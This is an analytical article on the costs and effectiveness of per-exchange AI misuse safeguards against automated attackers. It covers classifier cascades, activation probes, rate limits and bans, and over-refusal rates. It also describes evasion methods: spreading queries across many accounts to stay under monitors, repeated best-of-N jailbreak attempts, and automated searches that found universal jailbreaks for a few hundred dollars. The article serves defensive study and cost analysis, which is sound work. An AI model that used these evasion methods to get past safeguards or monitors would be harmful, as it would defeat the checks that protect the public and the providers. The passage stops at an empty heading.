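# Are safeguards on every AI exchange worth their cost against automated mass misuse?

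## What is a per-instance safeguard, and what changes when misuse is automated?

Companies that offer large AI systems, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, check how people use them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. Many of these measures work on one conversation or one customer at a time. Software scores each request and answer, and a cap limits how fast an account can send requests. The provider pays to check all of its traffic, most of it harmless, while an attacker can write a script that tries thousands of times at little cost. Does the provider's spending still protect against such automated attacks, or would some of the money do more good elsewhere?

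An *exchange* is one user request together with the system's response. An *instance* is one running copy of the system, one conversation, or one account, and a *per-instance safeguard* is a protection the provider applies to each instance separately. The most common kind is the *classifier*, a model that scores an exchange as harmful or harmless and can block it. A *flag* marks an exchange as apparently harmful, whether or not the safeguard blocks it. A flag on a harmless exchange is a *false positive*. A *rate limit* caps how many requests, or how much text, an account can send in a given time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on low-compute monitors for Google's models, describes separate monitors on input and output as now standard for frontier models.

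### The path of a request

A user who wants a guarded service to help with a piece of malware first needs an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's full set of safeguards, which includes an identity check through a service such as login.gov, so that a user who loses one account has trouble opening another. The provider pays for the check once per account, and every honest customer gives up a little time and personal data. A rate limit costs almost nothing to run, but it makes heavy legitimate users wait. How much either safeguard hinders an attacker depends largely on the price of a new account.

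The model's own training and the classifiers around it then stand between the request and an answer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The provider pays for it before release, and it needs no separate check at run time, but users lose out whenever the model refuses an innocent request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the model OpenAI released in September, reports biology test scores of 0.998 for responding safely to the most severe prompts and 0.978 for not over-refusing benign ones. The second score is slightly worse than its predecessor's.

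Classifiers cost money on every exchange. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, an input classifier reads the request first and immediately rejects it if it looks harmful. An output classifier then reads the request and answer together, and the system logs each block. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions trillions of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) passing through such classifiers, and the company's early-2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Providers can reduce the cost by running a cheap check before a more expensive one. OpenAI, for instance, reads patterns in Astra's internal activations as the model writes, and if they suggest a problem, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs.

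A safeguard can respond to a flagged exchange without refusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes hard interventions, such as blocking the output or replacing it with a canned reply, from soft ones, such as giving the model an extra instruction or having another model rewrite the answer. Anthropic uses a soft intervention when a classifier suspects spam or malware.

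Some safeguards then log the exchange. The two largest burdens of logging, storage costs and lost privacy, can fall on different people. With its model Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers them storage in their own cloud account, for which their cloud company bills them. Developers who build products on Claude also have work to do, since Anthropic advises them to store an ID with each call so that they can find offending content later.

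Reviewers of the logs start from the flags. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for the Azure OpenAI Service classifies each prompt and completion, then scores the customer's pattern of use on measures such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes thresholds that trigger automatic action and a queue for human review of edge cases. The provider pays for this labour after the event, and a false flag costs as much to review as a true one.

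Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In egregious cases, a person reports the user to the authorities. Anthropic's *Platform Security* page lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, along with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. A banned attacker has to replace the account, while an honest customer banned by mistake loses service until somebody reads the appeal.

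### Blocking now and detecting later

Some of these layers act before the user receives the answer and others only afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) mentions classifiers of both kinds. A real-time block can prevent harm from that exchange, but it is usually based on only that conversation, and any delay it adds affects every user. Later detection can use weeks of history, a slower and larger model, or a human investigator, but by then the user already has the answer.

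How much that matters depends on the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, a ban after the tenth exchange still protects people. But a fraudster who needs one persuasive letter per victim gets something usable from every exchange, so a ban only stops later letters.

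Catching an attack in time is also harder than catching it at all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on traces, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes. When the harmful task was split into pieces, monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the harm window on only 33–50% of harmful traces. Language models generated the traces, so rates on live traffic may differ. The same monitors also flagged requests that the model had refused, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. Such a flag is a mistake when the goal is blocking, since there was nothing left to block, but less clearly so when the goal is later detection, because a refused request is still evidence about the account that sent it.

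### What a script changes

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past the classifiers guarding Claude in a demonstration with eight levels. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants, counting only those who passed at least one level, spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, or about 80 chats per person per hour. Four of them cleared every level. A hypothetical script using 100 accounts, each limited to 60 requests an hour, would make 6,000 attempts an hour. At one cent per request, it would match the volume of the whole demonstration in 50 hours for $3,000.

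A script's attempts will often be worse than a skilled person's, and the number of attempts alone doesn't measure the danger. But the gap in skill is narrowing as models take over the attacking. OpenAI tests Astra with automated attackers that read its answers and adjust over several turns. It scores the results by attack budget, the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes at a given budget only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

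Automation also makes time a less suitable measure of how strong safeguards are. Clymer and colleagues use this measure. In their method, the developer pays a red team to try to get round its safeguards and have a set of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, adds hours for each ban, and then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much effort. This suits the attacker they have in mind, a novice working alone with less than $30,000. Once software makes the attempts, the attacker is limited by money and accounts rather than hours, so a safeguard that would take a person many hours to get round may be cheap to defeat.

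Attackers can also spread their attempts across many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers. In its setup, a provider monitors a set of accounts for a week, and an attacker who controls some of them divides the queries so that each account sends about as many as a typical harmless one. A rate limit does not help, because no account exceeds it. No single account is unusual either, so any signal would lie in how the accounts relate to one another.

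Misuse by agents has the same structure. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard monitor, at modest false-positive rates, caught essentially every attack when the pieces of the task appeared in one context, but only 20% when they were spread over several accounts. The paper also describes a real campaign against thirty victims, which Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions.

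### What a script leaves in place

On a hosted service, every automated attempt still has to go through an account and stay within its rate limit. (This doesn't hold for *open-weight models*, whose published parameters anyone can run without the developer's safeguards.) More attempts raise the attacker's chance of success, but where the provider keeps logs, they also leave more records. Anthropic says that outside its demonstration it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them more closely. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that a monitor they had built for distributed attacks also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training), because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

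The trail helps only a provider that can read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing, and acknowledges that its existing safety checks for them evaluate each interaction on its own. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention because of this limitation. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is now testing a zero-retention system that would look for misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal.

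*Population-level detection* means looking for misuse in patterns across many exchanges or accounts. For example, Anthropic's Clio summarizes and clusters conversations from many users to show patterns of use, while a companion technique called hierarchical summarization condenses individual users' interactions to flag possible harm. Anthropic credits both techniques, together with its classifiers, with uncovering a commercial influence operation that used Claude to run more than 100 social media bots. Anthropic chose to publish this case, so it is evidence that such detection can work, but we can't infer much from it about how much misuse goes undetected.

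*Population-level defence* is the wider category, covering any measure that acts on the whole body of traffic, accounts or potential victims, inside the provider or outside it. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security teams more of Astra's hacking ability than ordinary users get, so that they can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the update, no matter how many accounts the attacker holds or whether the attacker uses OpenAI's model.

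### Effective and worth its cost

Before its public demonstration, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype of its classifiers with a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. The prototype was effective by that test, but Anthropic judged that it might not be practical to deploy because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power.

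A safeguard's effectiveness is how much misuse it stops. Whether it is worth its cost also depends on what it costs everyone concerned and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Let H₀ be the expected yearly harm with all other measures in place, H₁ the expected yearly harm once the provider adds the safeguard, and C the safeguard's full yearly cost. The safeguard is worth having if H₀ − H₁ exceeds C and no other use of C would do better.

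A safeguard can be worth its cost on its own but not when added to another safeguard. Suppose, hypothetically, that one kind of misuse does $50 million of harm a year. Screening every exchange costs $10 million and by itself cuts the harm to $20 million, so it is worth buying. Detection across accounts costs $2 million and by itself cuts the harm to $25 million. Both together cut it to $18 million. For a provider that already has detection across accounts, adding screening would cost $10 million and prevent only another $7 million of harm, so it would not be worth its cost even though its classifiers are just as accurate.

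The result depends heavily on what C includes. Computation is the easiest part to see, though it can be hard to price. OpenAI says that the system watching for unauthorized actions by Astra itself comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Errors are easier to overlook. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever layer is responsible, because the user does not care which layer it was. The undefended model refused 8% of 100 harmless test prompts, and 39% when an added instruction primed it to refuse. Such an instruction needs almost no computation, so a provider that counted only computation would leave the extra refusals out of C.

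Labour includes upkeep as well as the work of reviewers and investigators. The AI Security Institute lists maintenance as a separate type of safeguard, and Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays bounties for new jailbreaks and updates its models against them every 24 hours. Customers lose privacy when a provider keeps logs, even if nobody misuses them, and the provider loses business when a bank or a law firm declines to use a model that keeps records.

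Besides blocking legitimate use by mistake, a provider may deliberately forbid something that honest people need. For example, defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks in writing these exploits under its default safeguards, and 92% with the access that OpenAI grants to vetted defenders. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that they could interrupt work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

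## When do many cheap attempts defeat a safeguard?

A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests can stop one attacker and barely slow another, depending largely on how many successes each needs. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison gas needs only one correct answer. A scammer who wants a personal letter for every victim needs a new answer each time, so the harm grows with the number of successes. The same is true of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, because it requires many answers.

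### When one success is enough

Let p be the probability that a single attempt gets a harmful answer past the safeguards. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, then all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the safeguard. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is below 100% because some attackers will succeed two or three times in that many attempts and others never will. After 500,000 attempts, it is over 99%. When the chance per attempt is this small, the result depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of attempts, so if a safeguard is ten times harder to pass, an attacker needs ten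 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. To hold an attacker with 500,000 attempts to a 1% chance, the provider would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 50 million.

Whether anyone makes that many attempts depends on the price. If each attempt costs c, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, so the *cost per success* is c/p. At one cent an attempt and p = 1 in 100,000, a success costs $1,000. The attack pays if a success is worth more than that to the attacker. That price might deter someone who is merely curious, but the novice whom Clymer and colleagues have in mind can have almost $30,000 to spend. A classifier that blocks 95% of attempts gives hardly any protection if it is the only safeguard, because 90 attempts at one cent each cost 90 cents and give a 99% chance of at least one success.

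An attack costs more if the attacker can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a model on 50 harmful requests, 100 times each. Three automatic evaluation methods put the share of requests that succeeded at least once at 50%, 80% and 100%, while manual inspection put it at about 42%. An attacker has the same trouble judging answers. If 100 plausible answers get through for every correct one, and checking each one costs $5, checking adds $500 to the $1,000. An experienced chemist might check for less, and a novice may be unable to check at all.

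The value of a success also varies between attackers, so Clymer and colleagues treat the time that would-be attackers will invest as a distribution rather than a single figure. They also estimate how the chance of causing harm rises with that time. An attacker who needs r answers, and could get Q a day from an unguarded model, would spend r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past them, so the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days and more people give up before finishing. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the harm that the same people would do without an AI assistant.

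The same reasoning works with dollars in place of days. But Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. With so few requests needed, the safeguards can add little delay.

### When every success adds harm

Without a classifier, the scammer pays one cent a letter. A classifier that blocks 95% of attempts lets one in twenty through, so each letter that gets through costs him 20 cents. Blocking a share b of attempts multiplies the cost per success by 1/(1 − b), so the last few percentage points are the most valuable. Going from 95% to 99% raises the cost fivefold, as much as going from no classifier to one that blocks 80%.

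The multiplier is the same for the poison recipe, but that attacker pays the higher price only once. The scammer pays it for every letter, so the scam is profitable only if the average letter brings in more than that. If the average return is 10 cents, letters at 20 cents lose money and a scammer who tracks profits will stop, so the harm falls by 100% rather than 95%. If the average return is $1, the profit per letter drops from 99 cents to 80 cents and the scam stays profitable. The harm then depends on whether the scammer can make more attempts. With a fixed budget, or a rate limit the scammer can't evade, the scammer gets 95% fewer letters. Otherwise, the scammer can send 20 times as many requests and reach as many victims as before.

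The scammer's other expenses weaken the effect. Suppose finding an address, sending the letter and handling the replies cost 50 cents per letter. The classifier then raises the total from 51 cents to 70 cents, a 37% increase. So this kind of safeguard has the most effect where the AI's answers are the attacker's main expense, as they may be in distillation.

### Attempts are not all alike

These calculations assume that p is the same for every attempt. Of the 50 requests discussed above, about 42% succeeded at least once in 100 tries. If every request had the same chance, p would be about 0.5%, and nearly all of them would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. But the result would be the same if 21 of the requests succeed fairly often and the other 29 never do, in which case only 42% would succeed even after 1,000 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* itself cautions that the best-of-100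 rate is not an estimate of the chance per attempt.

Better data exist for *prompt injection*, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has similar figures for an older model. The table compares the observed rates with those that 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts from the rate per attempt.

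| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 23 of 40 scenarios |
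| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

The formula predicts too much success in every row. The last row is the most lopsided. Anthropic's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and its 0.54% success rate works out to 15 successes, all in the same scenario. That many attempts revealed no weakness in the other 13. These rows probably overstate how well real attackers would do, because in the coding and computer-use tests Anthropic let its attacker practise on the test scenarios themselves.

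Differences in success rates between requests are enough to produce the gap. Suppose these rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If an attacker picks a new request at random for each of nine attempts, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the chance that all nine fail is 1 in 512. If the attacker picks one request at random and repeats it nine times, the chance that all nine fail is 1 in 10, because the request may be one that rarely succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the same two cases. Attempts on randomly drawn requests share one success probability, as the simple formula assumes, while repeated attempts on one request follow a different scaling law.

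*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed records of repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, that chance shrank much more slowly for most of the models, roughly following a *power law*, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts per request and a and b are constants. (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of failures once most requests have succeeded.) In the evenly spread example, the share of failures after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to cut it tenfold, and ten times as many again for the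 next tenfold cut.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the power law appears exactly when enough requests have a probability of success per attempt, p, close to 0. Specifically, the density of requests near p = 0 must behave like p^(b−1). The smallest Llama 3 model was an exception consistent with the theory. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no such concentration near 0, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. They also suspect that the pattern arises partly because benchmark writers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty. If so, it may not hold for real attackers' requests.

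Both ends of this spread matter, but to different attackers. A project that needs forty specific answers is held up by the hardest one to get, even if the other 39 come easily. An attacker who needs only one of the forty, whichever it is, can look for the easiest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) model the second situation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They give each query i its own probability p_i, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), and they find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p_i.

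A small test can easily miss the few queries that reliably defeat a safeguard. If one query in 10,000 does so, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a million queries in deployment would include about a hundred. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how the highest success probabilities rise with the number of queries in a small sample, then extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. These forecasts can help a provider decide whether to release a model, but the simulated attackers did not adapt their queries to the answers they got.

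Even a large test with no successes leaves some doubt. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from an American security think tank, mentions that by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a *universal jailbreak*, meaning added text that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 198,000 independent attempts would all fail about 14% of the time. The test result therefore makes that success rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and at that rate an attacker who made 500,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

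Mixed success rates also mean that a safeguard can help more against one kind of misuse than the other. In its coding tests, Anthropic added a layer that inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. For Opus 4.8, successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 2.09%, or by 70%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 15, or by about a third. An attacker who profits from every success would lose most of that income, but one who needs a single success could still get it in about two-thirds as many scenarios as before.

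### An attacker who learns

Stubborn requests make repetition less effective than the formula suggests, but learning can make it more effective. An attacker who learns a little from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. Suppose p starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles with every 10,000 attempts. After 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 95%, compared with 39% if p had stayed constant. For such an attacker, the success rate over the first few thousand attempts is a poor guide to the rate in later ones.

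An attacker may also be able to reuse what they learn, so even mass misuse can begin with a search that has to succeed only once. Somebody who finds a universal jailbreak pays F for the search and then uses the jailbreak M times before the provider blocks it. The cost per success becomes F/M + c/p′, where p′ is the new, much higher chance of success per attempt. If a $1,000 search is followed by 10,000 scam letters, it adds only ten cents to the cost of each letter.

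M can be very large if the attacker shares the result. CNAS proposes that the US government judge a jailbreak partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce it and how many kinds of request it works on. Its other two criteria are whether the jailbreak still works in long conversations and agent tasks, and how dangerous the released material is. The last criterion comes closest to measuring the value of a single success, since information that is already easy to find is worth little.

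The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) gives the best-known costs for an automated search. It reports that the search defeated two deployed classifier systems, Anthropic's for about $330 and 660,000 queries and OpenAI's for about $210 and 800,000 queries. The search used accounts exempt from bans. Taken at face value, either sum is well within the budget of a novice with $30,000.

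But the two prices exclude labour. UK AISI says the search took months of research and development, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. If three months of expert work cost $60,000 (an assumed figure), the first attacker's F would be about 180 times the $330. Later attackers would pay much less if they could copy the work, and UK AISI withheld some details to make copying harder. It also notes that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who may have smaller query budgets and less time. Both companies had the results before publication and have since built mitigations against this particular search, so the two prices are for the systems as UK AISI tested them.

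Expertise can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. According to CNAS, UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. A provider that judges safety by how many attempts an attacker can make would miss such a threat, although few attackers have a government red team's skills.

The exemption from bans makes the two prices even harder to interpret. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind the result, that the search sets off many flags. UK AISI says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and it counts such a ban as an example of the batch-level monitoring it recommends.

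Clymer and colleagues also spare their testers from bans, because constant bans would leave less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. To compensate, their method adds hours for each ban a tester would have received. A separate team works out this penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal routes that the team can't try. The $330 and $210 figures include no such penalty.

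The penalty could range from trivial to decisive. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries had been flagged, the provider had banned an account after every ten flags, and each replacement account had cost $1. The search would have used up about 33,000 accounts and cost about $33,000 instead of $330, which is more than the novice has. If the provider had banned an account only after every 1,000 flags, the search would have cost $660.

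## What does it cost to screen every exchange?

In February 2025 Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers, which enforce a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude wrote many sample requests and answers to fit the list, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them, one to read requests and one to read answers.

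Anthropic then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker working through such prompts would need about 23 attempts per success instead of just over one, which raises the cost per success almost 20-fold. The *compute overhead*, the extra computation as a share of what the unguarded model uses, was 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

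A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models (an assumed figure) would pay $237 million for an overhead of 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic presented a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at roughly 1%, or about $10 million for the same company. The first change Anthropic made in developing the new system increased the overhead.

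### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 output classifier read only answers, and an answer can look harmless when read without the request. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer in light of the request as the model writes it.

Anthropic built the new classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that had previously screened only requests. It now also screened answers, which an even smaller model had done before, so screening cost 50% more. Testers found slightly less than half as many serious weaknesses per query as in the older design (2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000).

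### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so a large classifier that screens everything uses most of its computation on traffic a much smaller one could clear. In a *cascade*, a lightweight first-stage classifier screens every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic set its first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, and at that setting the classifier escalated about 10% of traffic.

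Let s1 be the cost of the first stage per exchange, s2 the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges escalated. The average cost per exchange is then

cost = s1 + e × s2

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula. They count only harmless exchanges in e because they assume harmful ones make up a negligible fraction of real traffic.

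Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much computation per exchange as its second. With s2 set to 1 and 10% of exchanges escalated, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the computation the second stage would use to read everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's computation, the same share that Anthropic reports. Escalating half as many exchanges would therefore save only about 12%, while a first stage that used no computation would save 77%.

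The formula is less reliable for absolute costs. Anthropic's cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier before it, but the updated second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of 1.8 from cascading, whereas the formula predicts 2.3.

A cascade can catch only the attacks that its first stage escalates, a weakness that its average cost doesn't reflect. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. About twice as many attacks then get through as with the second stage alone, which roughly halves the attacker's cost per success. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may find the weaker first stage easier to deceive, in which case the exchange would never reach the stronger second stage.

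### Reusing the model's own computation

In its last change, Anthropic replaced the small first-stage model with a *probe*. At each layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange looks harmful.

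The probe therefore needs only two operations per activation, one multiplication and one addition. Anthropic calculates the total for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, which it assumes has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe then needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier built from the smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations for each of its 4 billion parameters, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion. The separate classifier would add around 15% to the model's computation, and the probe less than 0.001%.

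A probe that screens an answer while the model is still writing it has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Anthropic instead gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false alarm brings a large one. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

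Anthropic tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the small classifier previously used as the first stage and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system therefore uses the probe in both stages. In the first, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones. In the second, the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the Haiku classifier.

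In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about one-eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Anthropic also reports an 8-fold reduction from the first cascade, and a reduction of about 40-fold from the exchange classifier.

Probes and cascades also shorten the wait for users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a probe can score an answer while the main model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier lags at least one step behind. A cascade adds a delay only for the few exchanges it escalates.

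### One per cent of which model's cost?

Anthropic gives the 1% figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage depends on how much the guarded model costs to run. With the same second stage and the same share of exchanges escalated, the overhead would be about 5% for a model that cost a fifth as much to run. The 23.7% figure for the 2025 classifiers comes from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop to 1% reflects both better screening and a change in the running cost used as the baseline.

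The overhead also depends on what the provider screens for. Anthropic's constitution for this system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary users write anything that resembles a question about them. However, Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that harmful hacking requests look very much like common requests from people defending their systems, and somewhat like everyday programming.

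When the first stage is nearly free, the overhead is the escalation rate multiplied by the cost of the second stage. An overhead of 1% at an escalation rate of 5.5% implies that the second stage adds about 18% to the cost of each escalated exchange. If a coding service had to escalate 30% of its traffic, the overhead would be 5.4%. The 1% figure is therefore best read as the cost of screening for a narrow and unusual subject.

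Compute overhead leaves out the cost of building and testing the classifiers. Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. It also found during development that bugs in the software around a classifier could let attacks through, so that software needs testing too. A probe has to fit the model whose activations it reads, so a new model needs a new probe. These costs don't fall when traffic does. If they came to $5 million a year, they would add 0.5% to annual running costs of $1 billion but 50% to annual running costs of $10 million. A company that builds its product on another company's model generally can't see the activations, so it has to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the provider's.

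### Is the cheaper system as strong?

Anthropic had outside testers attack each of its designs. It gave them access to the guarded model and eight forbidden questions about weapons, and they looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's writing. An answer passed if it met at least half as many points on the checklist as the unguarded model's answer did. Anthropic counted an approach as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got passing answers to more than five of the questions.

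On the final system, the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours making the 198,000 attempts mentioned earlier. They found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The table compares the four designs, with the screening cost of the older one set to 100. (These are costs of screening alone, so the 3.5 in the last row doesn't mean an overhead of 3.5%.)

| Design | Relative screening cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand test queries | Production traffic refused |
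|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The savings are large enough that moderate errors in the cost figures wouldn't matter much. The evidence on strength is far thinner. If the final system were exactly as easy to defeat as the cascade before it, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were no stronger than the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. (Both calculations assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, which is generous to the data, since one skilled tester can account for several.)

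The rows differ in more than their classifiers. The four designs guarded three Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists. These changes make it hard to attribute any particular difference to the design. They probably helped the testers, though, so the results may understate the improvement.

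The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. The drop is smaller when measured against the older design in the table, which Anthropic rebuilt for this comparison and had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Replacing the cascade with the final system cut computation by a factor of eight but raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.05%. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm each refusal does.

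Anthropic designed, ran and graded these tests, all of which concern weapons of mass destruction. It presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but peer reviewers there don't repeat the red-teaming. Outside the reward programme, expert testers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort. UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, which cost $330 in queries, is another reason not to read too much into a test in which people did most of the searching.

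### Google's probes

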